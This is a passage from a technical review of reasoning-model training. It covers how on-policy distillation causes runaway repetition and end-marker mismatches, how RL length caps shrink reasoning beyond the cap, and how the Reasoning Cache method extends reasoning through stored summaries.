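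The reported average gain is about 3%, but it varies with the teacher. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the new method's average score was 66.6%, compared with 59.4% for the best rival method in the main comparison and 52.8% for SFT on the teacher's traces. With gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 77.6%, 75.1% and 68.3%. In a separate comparison using smaller models, the new method and on-policy distillation were practically tied. The new method solved 33.8% of the 2024 AIME and on-policy distillation 32.9%, a difference of two answers in 240, and on MATH-500 the new method was 0.2 points behind. If reversed exposure bias did great damage to on-policy distillation, a method designed to avoid it should have won more clearly. The new method does need less memory and time. Wang and colleagues did not count loops.

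### Sudden growth in length

The damage to stability is easier to see. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At first, accuracy rose and almost no outputs were repetitive. Then, within about 30 updates, the share of training outputs that hit the token limit jumped to nearly 100%, from roughly a half for the smaller student and a quarter for the larger one. The share of highly repetitive outputs rose from near zero to between 30% and 60%. An output counted as repetitive if it was long and its last 10,000 characters compressed to less than a tenth of their size. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped at the same time. All three student-teacher pairs tested behaved this way.

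The proposed explanation is that the teacher's feedback rewards repetition, because a loop is easy to predict and a stronger model may predict it even more confidently than the student does. Suppose the student continues a loop with probability 0.99 and the teacher with 0.9999. Each token that continues the loop then has an advantage of about 0.01, while a token that leaves it has an advantage of −4.6. The update makes the student more likely to keep looping, which is correct for an objective that only rewards matching the teacher.

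Luo and colleagues report that repetitive tokens had larger advantages than other tokens from the start of training, but were at first too rare to matter. After the jump, they made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantages were four to nine times those of other tokens. More repetition in one round of training attempts then led to more in the next.

The choice of teachers probably made this worse. Luo and colleagues used two distilled models that are also prone to loops, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and, to a lesser degree, OpenThinker3-7B. They did not try a teacher trained with RL. But QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL, still continued one of its student's loops.

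Their remedy adds a KL penalty, or anchor, to keep the student close to its starting point, and mixes ordinary SFT on correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 into every batch. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 45.5% |
| on-policy distillation | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| with both remedies | 36.1% | 47.6% |

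The headline gain of 7.2 points was for the smaller student, while the larger one gained 3.8. Without the remedies, on-policy distillation did worse than plain SFT for both students. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, the anchor alone raised the smaller student's average from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the traces raised it to 35.7%. Most of the improvement came from putting off-policy text back into training.

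### Two end markers for one decision

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) offers a more mundane explanation. A base model, which has had no chat training, typically ends a text with an end-of-document token, while a chat model ends its reply with an end-of-turn token. If a base model learns from a chat model, both may predict a stop at the same point but with different tokens.

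In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. Early in training, the student gave its own stop marker a probability of about 0.8 and the teacher's about one in a hundred billion. If the teacher gives the student's marker a probability of 0.001 and its own 0.9, the student's marker has an advantage of $\log(0.001/0.8)\approx-6.7$, which heavily penalizes the student for stopping at the right moment. The student never writes the teacher's marker, so it never learns to use it. In the experiment, the probability of the student's own marker fell to nearly zero. Many of the overlong outputs contained the correct answer early on, followed by repetition.

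Adding up the probabilities of all end markers and treating them as a single decision to stop greatly reduced the excess length in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 students. In the example, this makes the advantage $\log(0.901/0.8)\approx+0.12$. Having the software accept either marker as a stop signal made no difference, because the feedback remained the same. In Gemma 3, the base and chat models list the same end markers in their settings and differ only in which one training made more likely.

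The mismatch does not explain everything. In a run with another model family, K2-Horizon, the student learned the teacher's marker, but much later its outputs still grew to the limit, with or without the correction. Yang and colleagues say that this late growth resembles what Luo and colleagues saw, and regard the two explanations as complementary. The timing supports this view, because a marker mismatch penalizes stopping from the first update, whereas the students in Luo and colleagues' experiments trained normally for a while before suddenly changing.

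*SimpleOPD* partly tests the two accounts. Its teacher can reason for over 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, while the Qwen and Intern-S2 students were limited to about 32,000 per attempt during training. Such a teacher often gives the end marker little probability where the student ought to stop. Removing all feedback on end markers made training more stable, but the share of unfinished outputs still rose sharply later on. Anchoring the student to its starting model brought that share down to almost zero. Penalties on stopping therefore explain only part of the rise. The rest has another cause, which can't be identified from the anchor's effect because the anchor limits every kind of change.

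In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) connect the end marker to a more general weakness. A student can learn little from this kind of feedback where it gives almost no probability to the tokens that the teacher finds likely. The feedback discourages the tokens the student writes without showing it which ones to write instead. Computing the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary doesn't help much, because the update for each token is still proportional to the probability the student gives it.

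A bad mismatch can also disturb the rest of training, since all positions share the same weights. Zhang and colleagues examined 200 positions in one batch and estimated how strongly each one's update affected the others. One end marker with an advantage of −22.5 accounted for 32% of the total influence. When they updated the model on one position alone, the token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage, but in ordinary training it did so only about half the time.

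Researchers found that prior supervised fine-tuning helps because it gives the student some probability on the teacher's preferred tokens. Where that probability was too low, they switched to the forward KL, which increases the probability of the teacher's token even if the student never writes it. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the usual method. The combination makes sense because the student's own text supplies the contexts, and the forward KL ensures that the student is trained on the teacher's alternatives.

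### A teacher that already has the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a second copy of the same model with the correct solution added to its context. This avoids any mismatch of markers or vocabulary, but it can also damage reasoning in nearly the opposite way.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often models used ten words that signal doubt or a change of plan, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". After self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B used 7.9 of them per 1,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, down from 10.6, and its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.9%. Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also became less accurate on average.

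The teacher rarely predicts "wait" because it already has the solution in its context, whereas the student may need to stop and check. Peng and colleagues searched 3.9 million tokens for places where such a word was the student's most likely next token but not the teacher's. They found 9,807, nearly all at points where the student was relatively uncertain. The training used the forward KL over the whole vocabulary, so the reverse KL can't be the cause here.

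The researchers link the drop in accuracy to the lost words, but their own tests weaken the evidence for that. When they removed the feedback on the most uncertain half of the student's tokens, the words returned to 10.7 per 1,000 but accuracy stayed at 33.9%. A gentler method, which mixed the original model's predictions into the teacher's at risky points, raised accuracy to 40.6%, although the words recovered to only 8.6 per 1,000. The loss of these words may be a symptom of the underlying problem. Most of the experiments also trained the student on attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, much shorter than the outputs in the final tests.

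### Adding a reward for the result

The failures of on-policy distillation show why on-policy sampling is not enough on its own. Sampling determines the contexts in which the student is trained, but what it learns there depends on the feedback, and a teacher can give bad feedback even in the right contexts. If the teacher would continue a loop, distillation trains the student to continue it, whereas an outcome reward gives no credit to an attempt that never reaches an answer.

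The reward is still not indispensable. An anchor, some imitation of complete traces, and agreement on how to stop each addressed the growth in length, and none of them checks an answer during training. A reward is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the teacher handles the student's text. Agarwal and colleagues had already suggested combining the two, with a weight of $1-\alpha$ on the reward and $\alpha$ on the teacher's feedback.

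Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* that a simple mixture of reward and distillation can also fail. When they combined GRPO with self-distillation on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, their Qwen3-1.7B models collapsed within 500 updates. The reward and the teacher's signal conflicted at roughly 40% of token positions. This is expected because GRPO makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including those the teacher would make less likely.

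The two updates can also differ greatly in size. If the reward's update is $\kappa$ times as large as the teacher's, the student moves away from the teacher whenever the cosine of the angle between the two updates is below $-\alpha/((1-\alpha)\kappa)$. Jiang and colleagues found that training tended to collapse permanently at around $\kappa=5{,}000$. With equal weights, the threshold at that ratio is −0.0002, so even a very slight conflict between the updates moves the student away from the teacher. Training remained stable when the researchers brought the updates to a similar scale and dropped the teacher's feedback at positions where it opposed the reward.

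## How the training length limit caps later reasoning

An outcome reward needs a finished answer to score, so developers cap the length of each attempt during RL training. An attempt that reaches the cap without an answer usually receives no reward. The cap is meant to save computation, but it can also change how long the model reasons after training, even when the cap no longer applies.

### Why RL runs have a cap

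Generating rollouts takes most of the time in an RL run, and *MiroMind-M1* (2025) identifies long rollouts as a main bottleneck. In a transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the compute for a rollout can grow with the square of its length. At that rate, a 64,000-token rollout takes 16 times as much compute as a 16,000-token one. Longer rollouts also use more memory, so fewer fit on a machine at once.

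Long attempts are also harder to learn from. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If a single bad step ruins an attempt of 50,000 tokens, the update penalizes all 50,000, and only many more attempts can average out the noise. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) attributes slow convergence and high variance in training to very long outputs.

If every unfinished attempt earns zero reward, a sound but slow argument that gets cut off scores the same as a loop. Such slow arguments can be more common than loops. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B was 77% accurate with 64,000 tokens on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics problems. But it fails to finish 79% of its responses within 8,000 tokens. Under an 8,000-token cap, at most 21% of its attempts can therefore earn a reward, and at least 56% would have been correct with more tokens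 but earn nothing.

### Ahead at the cap, behind beyond it

Zavidnyi and colleagues measured what such a cap does to three small open reasoning models. They trained each one on DeepScaleR with GRPO for up to 300 updates, using eight rollouts per problem and giving unfinished rollouts a reward of zero. They did 18 training runs, with two caps per model and three random seeds per cap. All the caps were well below the length the models usually needed. They then tested the models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME at increasing token budgets, up to 64,000 for Qwen and 16,000 for the other two. The table compares each model before and after training, averaged over the seeds.

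| Model and training cap | Accuracy at the cap | Accuracy at the largest budget | Average tokens at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4k | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.1% | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8k | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1k | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,900 → 1,100 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2k | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,900 → 1,900 |
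| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1k | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,100 → 1,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2k | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,100 → 2,000 |

Trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 points above its starting model at that budget but 30.2 points below it at 64,000. All 18 runs showed this reversal. On average, the trained models were still ahead at twice their cap, but all of them had fallen behind by eight times the cap. The researchers call this effect budget internalization. Above the cap, the starting model keeps using more tokens and solving more problems as the budget grows, while the trained model barely does either.

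With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting Qwen model left 7% of its AIME answers unfinished. After RL training with a cap of 8,000 tokens, it left none unfinished but solved about a third fewer problems. The truncation rate doesn't capture that loss, so by that measure alone RL would appear to have made the model completely stable.

The effect also appeared when the researchers trained on Reasoning Gym, a collection of 104 types of automatically generated puzzles, and tested on the AIME. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, Qwen gained 31.1 points at the cap and lost 25.0 at 64,000 tokens. Nemotron, with a cap of 2,000 tokens, became worse at using a larger budget while barely improving at the cap. It gained 0.6 points at 2,000 tokens and lost 10.6 at 16,000.

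### Asking the trained model for more

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether the Qwen model trained with the 4,000-token cap could still reason at length but was stopping too soon. They removed its final answer, added "Wait", and had it continue, up to four times per problem. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy on the AIME did not change.

The researchers conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself instead of only teaching the model to stop early. This goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. Adding "Wait" lengthened the average output by only about 2,600 tokens, to roughly 7,600, while the starting model used 27,300. In one printed example, the model repeatedly confirms the answer it already has. The intervention therefore produced more checking but never got the model to reason at its old length. The experiment does show that a user can't recover the lost accuracy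 just by adding "Wait".

Telling the model its token cap also did not work well. The researchers trained further versions with a sentence in the prompt that accurately stated the cap. If a model linked its brevity to that sentence, removing the sentence should have restored the long reasoning, but it restored only a little. The version trained with a 4,000-token cap averaged 2,500 tokens with the sentence and 5,600 without it. Without the sentence, it solved 52.2% of problems, compared with 76.1% for the starting model. But each version was trained with only one cap, so nothing in training required it to learn what the number meant.

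In the reverse experiment, the researchers cut off the untrained Qwen model at 4,000 tokens and prompted it for an immediate answer. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy rose from 4% to 60%, close to the 67% of the model trained with that cap. On the AIME, it rose only from 0.6% to 9.4%, while the trained model reached 35.9%. Most of the gain at the cap in science therefore came from giving answers the model could already have given. In competition mathematics, RL also taught the model to reach the answer in fewer steps.

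### Changing one part of the training at a time

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues next repeated the Qwen run with a cap of 8,000 tokens, changing one thing each time. They also tried two versions of SFT. The table shows AIME accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Each row comes from one training run and 60 problems, with margins of error of up to about 11 points, so only the large differences are meaningful.

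| Training | Accuracy at 8k | Accuracy at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| harder problems | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| unfinished rollouts left out | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| extra penalty near the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| forced answers | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| no averaging by rollout length | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| weak KL penalty | 47.1% | 56.2% |
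| strong KL penalty | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| SFT on naturally short traces | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| SFT on artificially cut traces | 18.5% | 40.4% |

**Problem difficulty.** At 8,000 tokens, the starting model left 24% of its responses unfinished on the easier problems, which came from the grade-school collection GSM8K, and 99% unfinished on the harder set. The cap was about twice the model's median response length on GSM8K, less than half the median on DeepScaleR, and about an eighth of it on the harder set. The damage was small on GSM8K and large on the other two. Whether a cap does harm seems to depend on how it compares with the length the model needs.

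One variant added a length penalty that grew from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens before the cap, and it lowered accuracy at both budgets. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, describes a more extreme case, in which a model was trained only on questions it never solved. Correctness gave no signal, so the model could learn only from the length penalty, and more training shortened its answers and lowered its accuracy.

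Removing the length bias from GRPO's averaging over each rollout's tokens changed almost nothing, although the bias had been a plausible cause.

A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the starting model, preserved much of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens but removed nearly half of the gain at 8,000. A penalty ten times weaker removed less of the gain at 8,000 tokens but did not preserve much of the accuracy at 64,000.

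With forced answers, the software ended the reasoning of each unfinished rollout, gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer, and scored the answer. A long attempt could then earn a reward, so the model had little pressure to be brief. The loss at 64,000 tokens and the gain at 8,000 both nearly vanished.

None of these changes kept both the full gain at the cap and the original accuracy at 64,000 tokens. This is partly expected, because a model that learns to finish within 8,000 tokens has to write less than it used to. Ideally, the model would write less only when its budget is small, but it had no information about its budget in these runs.

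### Cut traces and naturally short ones

The two SFT runs show that RL is not the cause as such. In both, Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on its own correct attempts, all limited to about 4,000 tokens, with the same settings and number of updates. They chose the attempts differently:

- For the naturally short traces, they kept attempts that the model had ended by itself within 4,000 tokens.
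- For the cut traces, they took longer attempts, stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, prompted for an answer, and kept those in which the answer was right.

Training on the cut traces lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens by 38.4 points, more than any of the RL runs did, while training on the naturally short traces did no harm at that length. The model trained on cut traces had learned from thousands of examples that reasoning breaks off at some point and an answer follows, whether or not the argument is finished. The cut traces and capped RL both censor length, meaning that an outside limit hides how long the reasoning would have run. Here, censoring lowered accuracy without any reward or negative gradient.

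One RL run complicates this. It excluded unfinished rollouts from the update, so every remaining rollout had ended naturally, as in the harmless SFT run, but accuracy at 64,000 tokens still fell to 59.7%.

The difference may be that RL repeats the selection. Each update makes short successes more likely, the next rollouts come from the changed model, and the cap again excludes the long ones. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own concise answers shortens its output far more when the answers are freshly generated. If this is right, a cap can censor the training data in two ways, by cutting attempts short and by repeatedly restricting which attempts count. On-policy sampling, which is supposed to help with long outputs, would make the second kind of censoring worse.

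Forced answers prevented the effect in RL, but SFT on traces with forced answers produced the strongest version of it. SFT raises the probability of the whole trace, which may include the sudden switch from reasoning to answering. In the RL run, the software inserted that switch, so the model may never have learned to make it by itself.

### Leaving out unfinished rollouts

Many developers leave unfinished rollouts out of the update, a practice called overlong filtering. *Part I* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), a comparison of common RL techniques, tested it on Qwen3-8B and its base version with different length caps. Filtering clearly helped with a cap of 8,000 tokens but made little difference with 20,000. Many of the outputs cut off at 8,000 tokens were reasonable arguments that needed more room, and a zero reward wrongly marked them as failures. Those cut off at 20,000 were more often repetitive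 text that would never have ended.

This disagrees somewhat with the table, where filtering at 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy at the cap from 50.4% to 38.3%. One possible reason is that Qwen3.5-4B initially failed to finish about four fifths of its attempts, so filtering discarded most of the training signal.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in models with prior chat training, endless repetition made up a growing share of unfinished outputs as ordinary RL went on. With filtering, the share dropped and stayed low. They take this to mean that penalizing unfinished reasoning damages a model's sense of when to end a text. A less worrying explanation is that ordinary RL teaches a model to finish its ordinary long attempts but not its loops, so loops make up more of what remains unfinished even if their number stays the same. Filtering removes the pressure to finish, so more ordinary long attempts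 remain unfinished and loops make up a smaller share. Counting loops per hundred attempts would distinguish between the two explanations.

A training run that filters out unfinished attempts never penalizes endless loops, because they always reach the cap. When the cap is generous, most unfinished attempts are loops, so giving them zero reward is usually right.

### Where brevity costs little

Outside competition mathematics, the losses were smaller. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with a cap of 8,000 scored 2.2 points lower than its starting model in science and 1.0 point lower in programming. Its average output fell from 11,200 to 4,600 tokens in science and from 38,300 to 8,300 in programming. Nemotron, trained with a cap of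 2,000, instead gained 4.0 points in science.

On programming problems, the trained model used fewer tokens than the starting model and scored almost the same, 43% against 44%. But the starting model's score understates what it could solve. It left 45% of its answers unfinished at 64,000 tokens, often with a usable solution it hadn't submitted, while the trained model finished all of its answers. Forcing the starting model to answer at the limit raised its accuracy to 54%, although doing so only at the limit does not save the tokens.

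A smaller cap did more harm. The Qwen model trained with 4,000 tokens lost about 9 points on both benchmarks.

Longer outputs can also be less accurate for reasons other than the length limit. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and varied how strongly the reward favored brevity. Fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded the 16,000-token limit at the start. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the best version solved 24.7% of the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no length penalty solved 19.5% with over 12,000.

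Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found the most common one. In models with longer outputs, the most common answer was right on more problems, but a smaller share of the individual attempts agreed with it. Suppose one model's most common answer is right on five problems out of ten, and 90% of its attempts at those problems give that answer. Another model's is right on seven, but only 60% of its attempts give it. Ignoring correct attempts on the other problems, the first model's individual attempts are right 45% of the time and the second's 42%. A user who takes a majority vote over many attempts should still prefer the second model.

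This fits the idea that a long trace has more places to go wrong. But an unfinished attempt also counts as disagreeing with the most common answer, so truncation could account for some of the measured scatter. Whether a cap hurts depends on whether it leaves the model above or below its best length. On the AIME, the caps in the table pushed Qwen3.5-4B far below that length, while in programming they mostly removed text that did not help.

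### What a longer training budget can teach

Developers often choose a cap by raising it until accuracy on validation problems stops improving. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found that this method can set the cap too low. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to solve polynomial equations, using caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on new equations reached its best at a cap of 256, but accuracy on arithmetic with mixed operations, which the models had not been trained on, kept rising up to a cap of 4,096. The pattern held when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test, so it came from the training and not from the test limit.

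The training curves suggest why. With the two smallest caps, the model received almost no reward for a long time, until its responses suddenly became short and its reward began to climb. It had learned to produce the answer with very little working, which was enough for polynomial equations but did not transfer. With the largest cap, responses grew longer throughout.

Xue and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more steps might favor a general method. In their toy task, a learner has to discover a rule that moves every item one place around a circle, but the training data don't show where one of the items goes. With three items, the rule is 0→1→2→0, and the data show only that 0 goes to 1 and 1 goes to 2. A learner that can choose any one-step rule may send 2 anywhere. If it must instead get each answer by applying the same rule twice, the only rule that fits the data is 0→2, 2→1,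 1→0, which correctly sends 2 to 0 when applied twice.

The researchers prove that something similar holds for most large numbers of repetitions if the circle's size is chosen suitably. A chain of thought is a much looser kind of repetition, so this illustrates what could happen in language models but doesn't predict that it will. The experiments are also very small by current standards. Still, they suggest that low caps have a drawback that tests on familiar problems would miss, even at several token budgets.

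### Large models and high caps

Zavidnyi and colleagues used small models and low caps of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL alone, starting with a cap of 32,768 tokens. Even that cap seems to have been too low for some problems, since accuracy and response length jumped when the researchers doubled it.

As a rule of thumb, *e3* suggests a training cap long enough that doubling it would improve accuracy by no more than a fifth. When Qwen3.5-4B was tested on the AIME before training, doubling the cap from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens multiplied its accuracy by five, and doubling from 32,000 to 64,000 raised it by just under a fifth. By this rule, the training cap for problems of that difficulty should have been about 32,000 tokens. The shorter cap may be why Zavidnyi and colleagues found losses beyond the training cap while *e3* found gains.

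Raising the cap seems to reduce the damage. Among the versions trained with a stated budget, the one with 4,000 tokens scored 24 points below the starting model when it could write without a length limit, and the one with 16,000 scored 11 points below.

Several developers start with a low cap and raise it in stages, and their reports disagree about whether this leaves lasting harm.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose first training stage had a cap of 8,000 tokens. Its answers shrank from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME with a 32,000-token limit stayed about the same. In later stages with higher caps, both length and accuracy rose. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that accuracy fell and then recovered during an 8,000-token stage, and that the more compact reasoning helped in the following 16,000-token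 stage. *MiroMind-M1* also describes training in stages, and its 32-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter answers than a comparable Skywork model with little loss of accuracy. *FastCuRL* (2025) also reports that outputs grew again after the cap rose, but that the model began to repeat itself when the cap was very high.

*GLM-4.5* (2025) reports the opposite. SFT had already prepared the model to write up to 64,000 tokens. RL stages with lower caps made it "unlearn" this, and a final stage at 64,000 could not fully restore it. Training at 64,000 from the start worked better. The comparison may come from a smaller test model, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But it suggests that stages with lower caps are riskier for a model that already makes good use of 64,000 tokens than for one that wastes most of them.

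Even with a high cap, a model's outputs can exceed the training limit. QED-Nano's proofs averaged nearly twice its limit, although its final training also used Reasoning Cache, which splits attempts into segments.

The best evidence that large models can avoid the problem comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model. Its RL run also gave no reward for correctness to attempts that used up their budget, but the budget varied from attempt to attempt, and an effort setting in the prompt indicated its size. According to the report, RL widened the range of budgets over which performance kept improving. Zavidnyi and colleagues had suggested that varying the budget and revealing it in the prompt in this way might solve the problem.

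Beam differs from the small models in size, attempt length and its varying budget, so we can't credit its success to any one of these. The easiest way to find out would be to train Qwen3.5-4B again with varying, stated budgets and see whether it keeps its 78% at 64,000 tokens.

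## Reasoning past the training length in bounded segments

A model can reason for many times its trained length without writing one very long trace. Software can let it write a stretch no longer than those in its training, keep a short record of the result, delete the rest, and restart the model from the question and the record. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with RL.

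### Reason, summarize, discard

Each turn of Reasoning Cache has four steps:

1. The model reads the problem and the current summary, which is empty at first, and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. The same model reads the problem, the old summary and the new reasoning, and writes an updated summary of at most 2,048 tokens. Its instructions forbid it to add any new reasoning.
3. The software deletes the reasoning trace.
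4. The next turn starts from the problem and the new summary. The prompt asks the model to improve on the previous attempt, for example by checking it, trying another strategy or continuing where it stopped.

The answer from the last turn is used as the final answer. Twelve turns provide 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never has more than about 20,000 tokens of its own text in context. Because attention compute grows with the square of the length, this takes roughly a twelfth of the attention compute of a single 192,000-token trace. The user also chooses the number of turns, so if the model has learned to stop early because of a length cap in training, it cuts short only the current turn.

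Deleting the trace also deletes any loop in it. If every stretch of 16,000 tokens had a one-in-five chance of ending in a permanent loop, a single trace would get through twelve stretches without a loop only 7% of the time. With Reasoning Cache, each loop wastes one turn, as long as the summary doesn't carry it over.

Mistakes can survive the deletion. In one geometry problem from the paper, two squares share a corner, and the task is to find the side of one of them. In one attempt, the model put a corner of that square in the wrong place, found only solutions in which the square shrinks to a point, and guessed √2. The summary included both the wrong coordinates and the guess. In the next turn, the model repeated the mistake and again found only those solutions, but then recalculated the corner and got the correct answer, √3 − 1. The summary had described the derivation as incomplete, which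 may have made the guess easier to reject.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without further training. Its accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT contest rose from 39.8% in one pass to 56.7% after twelve turns. Developers seldom publish the maximum output length they use in training, but Wu and colleagues estimate that it was about 16,000 tokens for this model, since 99% of its traces finished within that length.

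The summaries worked best at two paragraphs or more. Passing on either the answer alone or the whole trace gave worse results. Shortening each turn to 8,000 tokens made little difference, but at 4,000 tokens accuracy fell substantially. Nearly half of the traces were then incomplete, and their summaries contained so little progress that the model tended to start over.

The method relies on the model solving a problem better from a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch. This was less true of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a specialized reasoning model, which sometimes ignored the summaries it was given and left important details out of those it wrote. It still improved, but by less.

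### Training on stored summaries

During training, the model runs three turns on each problem, and the software picks two of the three resulting summaries at random. The model then writes eight attempts from each. An attempt earns a reward if its final answer is correct, and GRPO compares the eight attempts that started from the same summary. No attempt exceeds 16,000 tokens, and training does not update the model on the summaries themselves.

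Later turns may produce different kinds of summaries than early turns do. To train on these later summaries with less compute, Wu and colleagues store summaries in a replay buffer. On the next pass over the data, the model starts from a stored summary and runs three more turns. After four passes, the model can have trained on summaries from twelve turns of reasoning without running all twelve at once.

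The stored summaries come from older versions of the model, so the starting points are off-policy, but the current model writes every attempt it is trained on. As in DAgger, the model practices in situations that its own earlier outputs led to.

The buffer helped most in long runs. On the 2025 AIME, the second stage of training with the buffer improved accuracy by 2.7 points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 points at 192,000. Without the buffer, it added only about 4 points at 192,000.

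### How much of the gain comes from training

The main result is a rise in the HMMT score from 40% to nearly 70% at about 512,000 tokens. The 40% matches the model's single-pass score before the additional training, so the rise reflects the combined effect of that training and a new way of generating text. The table separates these two effects at smaller budgets, 192,000 tokens for AIME and HMMT and 256,000 for the other two benchmarks. The ordinary RL used the same training problems, with a cap of 32,000 tokens.

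| Training and decoding | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no extra training, one pass | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| no extra training, Reasoning Cache | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| ordinary RL, one pass | 54.8% | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| ordinary RL, Reasoning Cache | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning Cache training and decoding | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |

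On HMMT, decoding alone accounts for 16.9 of the 26.5 points gained, and training accounts for the other 9.6. Ordinary RL would have supplied 3.5 of those 9.6 points. The remaining 6.1 depend on training with summaries and amount to about two of the contest's 30 problems. On IMO-AnswerBench, training contributes more than decoding, with 11.7 points compared to 5.4.

FrontierScience contains science questions, while all the training problems were mathematical. Ordinary RL did not improve single-pass scores on it, and Wu and colleagues conclude that their training teaches more general strategies. But with Reasoning Cache decoding, the ordinary RL model came within 0.6 points of their model, so on this benchmark the decoding method seems to matter much more than their training.

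Wu and colleagues also trained a version that checks its full previous attempt instead of a summary. It reached 62.1% on HMMT, close to the summary version, but only 61.2% on AIME. The summaries therefore seem to help beyond the practice the model gets in revising earlier work, although how much varies by contest. A single long trace can still score higher, as when Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solved 81.3% of the 2025 AIME in one pass of up to 81,000 tokens.

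Another test helps show whether RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. The researchers collected problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. With Reasoning Cache and 256,000 tokens per attempt, the starting model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. A model can therefore solve some problems that look impossible for it if it can build on its earlier reasoning, and training lets it solve more of them.

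### The price of a better proof

Qu and colleagues used Reasoning Cache in training QED-Nano and compared several ways of running the finished model on IMO-ProofBench. The last column shows the number of extra tokens per extra percentage point, both relative to one pass.

| Method | Grade | Average tokens | Extra tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pass | 40.0% | 93,690 | – |
| Reasoning Cache, three turns | 44.0% | 237,379 | 35,900 |
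| DeepSeek Math | 54.0% | 1,605,879 | 108,000 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 56.9% | 2,045,764 | 115,500 |

The last two methods also work on many proofs in parallel. In the DeepSeek Math method, the model grades each of its proofs several times and revises the best ones using the criticism. In recursive self-aggregation, the model writes a pool of proofs and then repeatedly writes new ones, each based on a few earlier proofs chosen at random. A language model picks the final proof by judging a knockout tournament.

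Reasoning Cache uses the fewest extra tokens per point gained, but it gains only four points. The other points could each take from 86,000 to 177,000 extra tokens, because the score for recursive self-aggregation has a reported margin of 5.9 points.

Three turns may also be too few to show what Reasoning Cache can do. In a separate test on ProofBench, the average grade was 40.0% after three turns, 42.4% after five and 54.0% after seven, using 579,000 tokens. This test probably used an earlier version of the model, since the final one scores 44.9% on ProofBench in a single pass. The jump after the fifth turn could partly be chance. If it is real, a longer run would compare much better with the parallel methods.

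More computation can also make answers worse. On IMO-AnswerBench, the DeepSeek Math method lowered QED-Nano's accuracy from 66.3% to 58.3%. The method uses prompts written for rigorous proofs, so the model rejected solutions that had the right answer but skipped details.

### Carrying over the last part of the trace

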